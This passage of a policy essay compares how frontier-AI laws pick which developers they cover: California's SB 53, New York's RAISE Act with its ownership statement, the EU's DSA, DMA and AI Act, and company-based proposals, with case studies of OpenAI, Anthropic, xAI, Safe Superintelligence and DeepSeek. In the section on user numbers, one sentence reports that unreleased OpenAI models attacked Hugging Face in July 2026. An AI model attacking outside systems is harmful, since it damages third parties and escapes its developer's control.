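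Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a second State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a laboratory with little revenue must report a critical incident but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to.

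California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are similar to those the California report recommended. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold requires a new law.

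The public can see only part of what developers filed in the first year. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The law lets companies put the required facts about a model in the system cards they already published with their releases, so readers may notice little difference. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with that reading. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been over a broken promise rather than a possible violation of state law.

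Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anything about the incidents until January 2027, and then only in anonymous, aggregated form. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators agree to rewrite it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley).

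The original act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered smaller models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced these criteria with California's two tests and dropped the only clause in either law aimed at distillation.

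Most of the duties are the same as California's, but New York's law is stricter in several respects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the system, charge large developers for its costs and write further rules. Its rulemaking power means it could ask for more information without going back to the legislature. MultiState points out that the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. California's law protects whistleblowers but also omits outside audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030.

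### New York's ownership statement

New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their main owners, which no other AI law described here does. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed an ownership statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one.

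The lighter rule for listed companies makes sense because federal law already requires them to disclose holders of more than 5 percent. Anthropic and SpaceX listed before the act takes effect, so both can use the lighter rule. If OpenAI is still private in January, it will have to give the longer list, which would presumably include Microsoft.

The statement covers beneficial owners rather than holders of record, the change Allison Herren Lee wanted in Section 12(g). But it includes only large stakes. If 900 people invested in a developer through an SPV, probably none of them would own 5 percent. The act also doesn't specify whether a "fifty percent or greater interest" means votes or a share of the profits. The special share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes carries no right to profits, so it may or may not count as such an interest.

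The ownership statement is therefore the closest thing in the two laws to a securities filing, but it contains no financial accounts. It may not be fully public either, because the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed but the act does not clearly require it to publish their owners. However, the clause that keeps incident reports secret does not mention ownership statements, so a journalist could ask for them.

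### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", and large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The ban on state laws would probably suspend most of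 SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, the leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, which neither state requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers have to follow the state laws unless Congress passes a bill that overrides them.

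Other proposals would leave states some room to regulate. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let a developer satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules by following the federal ones, but states could still set stricter rules. It would apply to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their research, and report material changes within four business days. The SEC sets the same deadline for a Form 8-K, which, unlike these reports, is available to investors.

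The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. This industry body would resemble the one that polices American stockbrokers. A government agency would supervise it, and its rules would bind every frontier developer. It would still need a threshold to decide which developers those are. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries that legal definitions of frontier models will increasingly diverge, and wants a federal body to write a single definition based on capabilities. That would suit the purpose of these laws, but it would bring back the timing problem that led regulators to choose compute.

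### The case for regulating the company

California and New York apply their revenue thresholds only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a large enough model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate by company instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they say a law could instead count only spending on computing.

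They argue partly that reasoning at run time has made training compute a worse guide to what a model can do. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, restart failed runs, and may soon have models that keep learning while people use them. Lawmakers have to specify which of these operations count, and two states could reach different answers about the same model.

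A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would have a worse defect, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. A spending test does not give developers that reason to avoid safety research, although spending on that research might count towards the total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage a company's security, or dozens of small models working together could do what one large model can. They compare AI developers with banks, where bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one.

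In a related paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball adds that developers change their models almost weekly. This makes it hard to say when a model counts as new. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but largely leaves each developer to explain in its framework what that means. A company-based law could instead require reports at fixed intervals, as the SEC does with the 10-K and 10-Q, covering everything the company had discovered since the last one.

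These are good reasons to regulate a developer's conduct as a whole, but weaker reasons to abandon compute as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a law could use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify a company and then regulate all its risky activities, which they call a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already does this in part, since its frameworks must cover security and internal governance. A test based only on spending would mainly add laboratories that spend a great deal without training any single model above the threshold.

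### Laboratories that a money test misses

Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory that has nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If it passed 10^26 operations with no revenue, California would require only incident reports until it released a model, and would not require a safety framework even then. Successful companies can also reach a revenue threshold late. Anthropic was already one of the world's leading developers in 2024, but its revenue that year may well have been below $500 million, since it had grown very fast to reach an annual rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025. A research-spending test would have covered such companies earlier.

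Neither measure covers a small team with efficient methods. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model imply about 3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. On that estimate, a company spending $100 million next year could build something that only a company spending $1 billion could build this year, and it would be far below his and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

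They reply that the most advanced companies will still pose distinct risks, and that watching them gives society early warning of what others will soon be able to do. That is a fair defence of regulating the frontier, but they admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies behind it, which would be left unregulated. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

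A law may not cover foreign competitors, and it is hard to enforce against them even if it does. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, wherever the developer is based. But a Chinese company can release a model's weights for anyone to download without an office or a bank account in New York. Even if the attorney general won a penalty, it would be difficult to collect, and the state would struggle to check the company's compute or research budget. American developers could complain that only they have to comply in practice. With duties as light as California's, this is not yet a strong objection, but it would become one if Congress added audits or a power to block releases.

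### Measuring the money and staying below the line

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 | Computing cost of one model above $100 million |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Yearly gross revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, original | Above 10^26 | Computing cost of one model above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, final | Above 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
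| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million a year on training |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Above $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

Neither state defines "gross revenues", names an accounting standard or requires an audit of the figure, although revenue looks like the easiest of these sums to check. Google's 2004 restatement raised its 2003 revenue by half without changing its profit. A developer that sells its models through a cloud company's platform may face the same choice between counting what customers pay and counting only what it keeps. Officials can consult the audited accounts of listed companies, but California relies on a private developer to judge for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, which is the arrangement the California report warned about. New York's office could demand the figure in the ownership statement, because the act lets the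 office decide what else the statement must contain.

The uncertainty matters mainly for companies with revenue close to $500 million, because the biggest developers earn far more than that. Such a company also gets more time, because if its revenue for the year passed $500 million in March, it would not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

Research spending is harder to measure. Accounting rules require companies to record research and development, but they have no category for advanced general-purpose AI, so managers would have to decide which salaries and computing bills to count. A company can also use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. The total also depends on how "spent" is defined. A laboratory that buys $2 billion of chips and writes them off over five years records $400 million a year in costs, while one that rents its chips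 records the whole rent at once. Staff may receive much of their pay in shares, and an investor may contribute computing power instead of cash.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say who would audit the total. A company's financial auditor could do it, but would need a standard to apply, and a private company might not publish the result. Tax returns offer a partial check, because companies can lower their US taxes by reporting research spending. A company that reported large research costs to the tax authorities would have difficulty convincing an AI regulator that it had spent very little.

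A developer could try to stay under a spending or revenue threshold by dividing its business among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled companies as one in banking and labour law, and because there are so few frontier developers that a sham division would be easy to notice. The affiliate clauses in the state laws support their view, since they combine the revenue of companies under common control. For example, Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before SpaceX bought xAI, so SpaceX's billions in revenue would have counted towards xAI's total.

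But the clauses would not count the revenue of a large technology company that financed a laboratory through a minority stake, supplied its computing and bought its research, unless the stake amounted to control. SB 53 also combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Its compute threshold applies to what "the person" used, so two sister companies that each did part of the training could argue that neither was a frontier developer. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which makes that argument much harder.

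Ewens and colleagues found that listed companies stayed below SEC thresholds mostly by changing how they raised money rather than what their businesses did. AI developers near a revenue or spending threshold could similarly avoid crossing it by choosing whether to rent or buy chips, delaying a purchase until January, or letting a partner collect the revenue. They currently have little reason to do so, because publishing a safety framework costs far less than an SEC registration and reveals much less to competitors.

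## User numbers and company valuation: the EU's platform laws

California and New York measure what a developer earns, while two EU laws count the people who use a service. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals mainly with illegal and harmful content online, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of the largest platforms over other businesses, combines the same user threshold with a test of turnover or market value. The EU adopted the two laws in September and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote them with social networks, online shops and search engines in mind.

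### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's threshold equals about a tenth of the EU's population. The act calls users "active recipients" and defines them broadly. Anyone who sees a platform's content during the month counts, even without an account or a purchase. A search engine's users count if they enter a query and see results. Someone who visits every day counts once, although companies do not have to track people across devices to avoid double counting.

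Except for small companies, platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly user numbers at least every six months. The European Commission can therefore often rely on a company's own figure. On February 17, 2023, Amazon disclosed that its store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five days later the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary finding that the store qualified for the strictest duties, according to *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), in which the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge.

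Once the Commission designates a service as "very large", the company has four months to comply. It must assess each year the risks its service creates, including risks to minors, elections and public security, and take steps to reduce them. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its advertisements. It must eventually publish its risk assessments and audit reports, though it can remove confidential parts. Fines can reach 6 percent of revenue, as Search Engine Journal notes. A service loses its designation if it stays below 45 million users for a full year.

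### Zalando and the 83 million visitors

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on its site through its Partner Programme. Only the second business makes it an online platform under the DSA, because a shop that displays its own goods is not hosting anyone else's information. More than 83 million people a month used the whole site. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them should count, an estimate based on the value of the partners' sales.

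The General Court rejected this in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers. Products sold by both Zalando and a partner appeared on one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as size. The court held that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as users of the platform.

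Zalando's method was flawed because the DSA's user count includes people who look at products, and people look at many products they never buy. Under the ruling, a company also cannot benefit from failing to measure its users. But Zalando's complaint about inconsistent counting was fair. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, said the Commission had counted Zalando's "visitors" but other companies' "users", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. After the judgment, the company told Euronews (2025) that the law was applied unevenly because there was no common counting method. A week later, the same court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

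Zalando appealed that November. Its six grounds include claims that the court reversed the burden of proof and wrongly presumed that visitors had seen the partners' information, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's search features but not for ChatGPT as a whole. Search Engine Land reported the first two figures below, TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* gives the third, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

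| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The count rose from just under the threshold to more than two and a half times as high in a single reporting period, but the Commission did not designate ChatGPT until August 31, 2026, eleven months after that period ended. According to TechRepublic, a Commission spokesman had said earlier that it would assess language models "case-by-case", so passing 45 million users would not automatically lead to designation.

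The delay was partly due to doubt about whether the DSA covers ChatGPT. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that the law applies only to intermediary services, broadly those that carry, store or find other people's information. ChatGPT writes its own answers, often without consulting the web, but it also has platform-like features, since users can build and share customised chatbots. The Commission called it a hybrid service and classed it as a very large online search engine.

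Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have given OpenAI protection from liability. That protection would probably have been narrow, because the DSA's rule for hosting services covers information that users supply, and a court might not extend it to text that ChatGPT generates.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan reads the designation as applying to its search function but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to the designated service, and they think the chat function may be one of these.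 This seems reasonable, since users see search results and ordinary answers in the same conversation. If they are right, the duties triggered by OpenAI's count of search users also extend to people whom that count leaves out.

ChatGPT can search the web without being asked to, so OpenAI could also raise or lower the count by changing how often ChatGPT does this, even if the number of people using ChatGPT stayed the same.

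In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The first platforms under the DSA published their risk assessments and audits about fifteen months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's in spring 2028, roughly two and a half years after the service passed the user threshold.

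### ByteDance and the valuation test

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks and online advertising. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
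- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service reached both of those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets all three thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. Most of a gatekeeper's duties concern how it treats competitors and business customers, but it must also report on its compliance and tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of other digital companies.

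ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, met the first condition only through its value. Its turnover in the EU was below €7.5 billion in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but the whole company was worth far more than €75 billion. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022. The Commission designated ByteDance on September 5, 2023, and the company challenged the decision in the General Court that November.

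ByteDance did not dispute its value or user numbers in court. It argued that most of its value came from its business in China, which had nothing to do with Europe. The EU supplied less than 5 percent of its revenue, and TikTok's European business would have accounted for only part of its value. ByteDance said it therefore did not have the significant impact on the EU market that the law requires.

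In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court explained why the DMA has two financial tests. High turnover shows that a company already earns money from its European users, while a high market value suggests that it could do so soon. The law refers to the value of the whole company, and ByteDance could use money made in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. TikTok's rapid growth in Europe also made it hard to argue that ByteDance's wealth had no effect on the market there.

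The court found that the Commission had made one legal error by dismissing ByteDance's low European turnover as irrelevant because the company passed the valuation test. The judges held that low turnover could help rebut the presumption if other strong evidence supported it. Low turnover alone could not be enough, since a company would then have to meet both financial tests when the law requires only one. ByteDance lacked the other evidence, so it lost the case on July 17, 2024, despite the Commission's error.

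The court required arguments that cast doubt on the presumption with "a high degree of plausibility". A company that meets this standard can get a full market investigation. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* notes that every service whose owner obtained an investigation in this way escaped designation. ByteDance appealed, arguing for a lower standard. On October 15, 2026, the advocate general advising the EU's highest court proposed dismissing the appeal (Schrepel 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments and does not bind the judges.

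The same valuation did not bring every ByteDance service under the law. In March 2024 ByteDance notified the Commission that its advertising service, TikTok Ads, also met the thresholds, but argued that the service was too small a part of the advertising market to be an important gateway. The Commission decided not to designate it.

### Putting a value on a private company

A listed company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. For a private company, the DMA uses the "equivalent fair market value". Its annex explains how to count users for each kind of service, but not how to calculate this value.

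In the TikTok Ads case, ByteDance supplied its own valuation, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100042 ByteDance* (2024), but the number is redacted in both the published letter and the General Court's judgment. Outsiders can therefore see that ByteDance exceeded the threshold, but not by how much or how the valuation was calculated. The method hardly mattered here, because the press reported in December 2023 that ByteDance was offering to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $268 billion, more than three times the threshold.

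For a company near €75 billion, the valuation method could decide the outcome. The usual headline valuation multiplies the price the latest investors paid by the total number of shares. Those investors often receive preferred stock with extra rights, so the ordinary shares may be worth less. When American start-ups grant options, they also get independent appraisals of their common stock for tax purposes, and these are often well below the investors' price. A company could defensibly be valued at either €90 billion or €60 billion. Averaging over a year is also difficult, because a private company may sell shares only once or twice in that time. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026.

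The valuation method hardly matters for the leading AI developers, as with Senator Reed's valuation test. A valuation test suits them better than a turnover test in one respect, because investors may value a developer highly before it earns much in Europe. But the DMA would not cover a highly valued developer with no product, because it also requires a company to have users.

OpenAI's position shows how much the other conditions matter. The DMA does not list AI chatbots among its ten kinds of service, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think designating ChatGPT as a search engine "no longer looks far-fetched". The business-user test would probably be easy to meet, because for search engines it counts businesses whose websites are in the index. The three-year condition is harder, because ChatGPT search had only 11.2 million users in the EU in 2024. If the DMA count is similar to the DSA one, the first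 three qualifying years would be 2025 to 2027, and OpenAI would not have to notify the Commission until early 2028. The Commission could act sooner, but it would have to show through a market investigation that ChatGPT already was, or soon would be, an important gateway with a lasting position.

OpenAI could not avoid the test simply by splitting ChatGPT search into several smaller services, because the DMA lets the Commission disregard divisions that a company makes to stay below the thresholds. But services that people use for different purposes count separately, even when a company offers them together, so OpenAI could still argue that chatting and searching are two services.

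### The AI Act's user criteria

The EU's AI Act mainly uses a training compute threshold to identify models that pose a systemic risk, but Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designating others. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data, its compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests. The other two are the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end users.

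The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption is weaker than the one for compute because it establishes only that the model has wide reach, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it. The annex sets no threshold for end users.

The DMA also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but it counts those that were active during the year, while the AI Act may count all those to whom the model was available. A developer that offers a new model to all its existing business customers could pass 10,000 on the first day, before most of them had tried it. A model that anyone can download without registering could spread to far more businesses and have no registered users. The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's duty to publish user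 numbers every six months, so the Commission may have to ask for them.

### Dangerous models with few users

User numbers measure reach, which matters for harms that grow with the size of the audience. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice or misleads people about an election does more damage with 185 million users than with 185,000. The General Court made a similar point about marketplaces like Zalando, noting that a large one can put dangerous products in front of much of the EU's population. User numbers also give a rough idea of how many people would suffer if a service failed.

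User numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. One skilled criminal could use a model to attack a hospital's computers, and the attack would be just as harmful if nobody else used the model. User numbers also measure the use of a service rather than the model behind it. If another company builds a product on OpenAI's technology, that product's users do not appear in the count for ChatGPT search. When OpenAI puts a much more capable model into ChatGPT, the count may not change.

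As the California report noted, user numbers are known only after release, so they cannot give regulators early warning. The unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have added to OpenAI's published user numbers, and a model that a developer keeps for its own staff would not add to that developer's numbers either.

The DSA partly makes up for this once a service is large. Its owner must assess the service's risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, so from January 2027 OpenAI may have to do this before making a major change to ChatGPT search. But the duty concerns the risks of offering the feature to the public in the EU, so it would not require OpenAI to report a dangerous model it never intended to release.

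## Where the comparison with shareholder counts holds and where it fails

A user count misses any model that a developer keeps to itself, and every other trigger has a gap of its own. The gaps are easier to see when several triggers are applied to the same few companies. The table below does this for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and two laboratories with unusual finances, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek. It uses one version of each trigger:

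- 2,000 holders of record, the general limit in Section 12(g)
- 10^26 training operations, from the 2023 executive order and the state laws
- revenue above $500 million in a calendar year, including affiliates, from California's SB 53
- more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research, from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause
- a valuation above $700 million, from Senator Reed's bill
- 45 million monthly users in the EU, from the Digital Services Act

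Each cell gives the date when the company reached that level, whether or not the rule existed then or would have applied to it.

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Safe Superintelligence | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of record | Unknown, no sign of it | Unknown, no sign of it | Unknown, no sign of it | Almost certainly never | Almost certainly never |
| Training compute | Early 2025 (estimate) | Probably 2025 | Early 2025 (estimate) | Unknown | Unknown |
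| Revenue | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | 2023, through SpaceX | Not by July 2026 | Perhaps 2026 |
| Research spending | Probably 2023 or 2024 | Probably 2024 or 2025 | 2025 at the latest | Unknown, but not 2024 | Unknown |
| Valuation | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | September 2024 | June 2026 |
| EU users | Mid-2025 | Unknown | March 2025, by buying X | Not by July 2026 | Unknown |

Many of these dates are uncertain. The compute dates for OpenAI and xAI come from outsiders' estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and OpenAI's revenue dates come from press reports. OpenAI's valuation date is an inference from Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. xAI's research figure is more certain, because SpaceX's filing shows $908 million of research spending in the first three months of 2025 alone, though that includes work on X.

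The three big developers met nearly every test except the shareholder count, so the choice of test mostly affects when they would have started reporting. Anthropic would have started in about 2022 under a valuation test and three years later under a revenue test. For the two smaller laboratories, the choice could determine whether they report at all.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, three months after its founding (Fortune, 2025). It raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation (McKay, *Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Raises Another $2B at $32B Valuation*). By July 2026, the data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion in total (智东西, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, 2026), so the company had raised about $4 billion beyond those two rounds, with much less publicity.

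That month the chip maker Nvidia made a further investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Neither company disclosed the amount, though several newspapers put it at $5 billion. SSI said the money would increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SSI still had no product or revenue. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

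A shareholder count would almost certainly not trigger reporting duties for this company. Its money came from a few large investors, and only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026. It would have been far below even the old limit of 500 shareholders, which included employees.

Only the valuation test clearly applies to the company. Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024, so their stake alone exceeded the $700 million threshold in Reed's bill. If the company's fiscal year follows the calendar year, the bill would have required it to register by the end of June 2026, four weeks before it announced the Nvidia deal.

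Whether Safe Superintelligence has passed 10^26 operations is unknown, but it could afford to. A widely used AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the company has done this, SB 53 doesn't require it to tell anyone outside until it releases a model or has a critical incident.

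### DeepSeek

DeepSeek had a famous model long before it had outside shareholders. Liang Wenfeng started it in Hangzhou in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put its value after the round at about $59 billion, though other reports gave somewhat lower figures.

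A valuation test would have been hard to apply before then. DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, but for almost a year and a half afterwards no outside investor had paid a price that could be used to value the company, so a regulator would have needed an appraisal.

The terms of the investment make the problem worse. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes in DeepSeek and no right to sell for five years, as 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* explains. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan directly and can vote. After a second round in the autumn, a new partnership holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, now valued at $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reports that the partnership's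 31 new partners include Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and that a company 99 percent owned by Liang runs both partnerships. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the new investors again have no votes.

Under the SEC's counting method, each partnership would normally count as one holder. Reed's valuation test could also exclude the partnerships' shares, because it leaves out shares held by affiliates, and a partnership Liang controls is probably an affiliate of a company he controls. The remaining shares might then be little more than the state fund's, which cost about $150 million. A company worth over $90 billion could therefore fall below a $700 million threshold, even if the test applied to Chinese companies.

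Anyone can still look up the partners' names in China's company register, but the register does not show how much they paid. An American Form D gives the amount but not the investors' names.

DeepSeek's revenue is close enough to California's $500 million threshold for the counting rule to matter. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026. Its *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by about September. At that rate, the last five months of the year would bring in $417 million, for a 2026 total of about $488 million. Slightly faster growth would take DeepSeek past the threshold. High-Flyer's revenue would probably count too, since SB 53 combines the revenue of companies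 under common control. In that case, DeepSeek might have passed the threshold years ago.

This would matter in California only if DeepSeek had also trained a model above 10^26 operations. Its V3 model used about a thirtieth of that, and the totals for its later models are not established. Better financial figures may come soon, because DeepSeek could list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

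### What carries over

The comparison with Section 12(g) holds best for the way the triggers can fail. The SEC counted shareholders as a proxy for trading, and AI regulators count computing operations as a proxy for what a model can do. Both choices were reasonable when officials made them, but either correlation can weaken while the legal text stays the same.

Langevoort and Thompson would replace the shareholder count with trading volume, a direct measure that is much easier to take now than in 1963. This would probably serve the law's original purpose better, but it would be even worse than the shareholder count at identifying AI developers. DeepSeek's investors can't sell for five years, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted transfers while private. A company can greatly influence other people's lives even if its shares hardly trade. A change that improves the trigger for investors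 may therefore do nothing for AI policy, or make it worse.

The counting method in a rule can matter as much as the threshold. The SEC uses a different method for foreign companies, which can generally stay outside Section 12(g) while fewer than 300 holders of a class of shares live in the United States. To count those holders, a company must look past brokers and banks to their separate customer accounts. This does not extend to the investors in an SPV, but it weakens the claim that a look-through is unworkable. The AI triggers depend just as much on the counting method. For example, xAI meets the revenue test in 2023 only if SpaceX's revenue is included.

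Exclusions usually have a sensible purpose, which makes it easy to miss how much they leave out. Congress left out employees because counting them would make it hard for companies to pay staff in shares. Reed left out affiliates because a founder does not need protection from himself. The EU exempted research so that scientists could work without filing reports. But most of Google's shareholders were employees, Liang's partnerships hold most of the outsiders' money in DeepSeek, and a developer may keep its most capable model in research for months. Legislators should test an exclusion on the companies they most want to cover, rather than on an average company.

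Companies also arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold, as Facebook did with restricted stock units. Ordinary business decisions can reduce a shareholder count just as much. DeepSeek's partnerships apparently exist to keep Liang in control and to discourage investors who want to sell quickly, and there is no reason to think anyone had an American reporting rule in mind. A clause against evasion, like the SEC's, would therefore not cover them.

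### People who never chose to invest

The comparison is weaker here because the reports would protect different people. Section 12(g) mainly protects people who own shares or might buy them, and they can refuse to invest, demand a lower price or sell. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack has no such choice.

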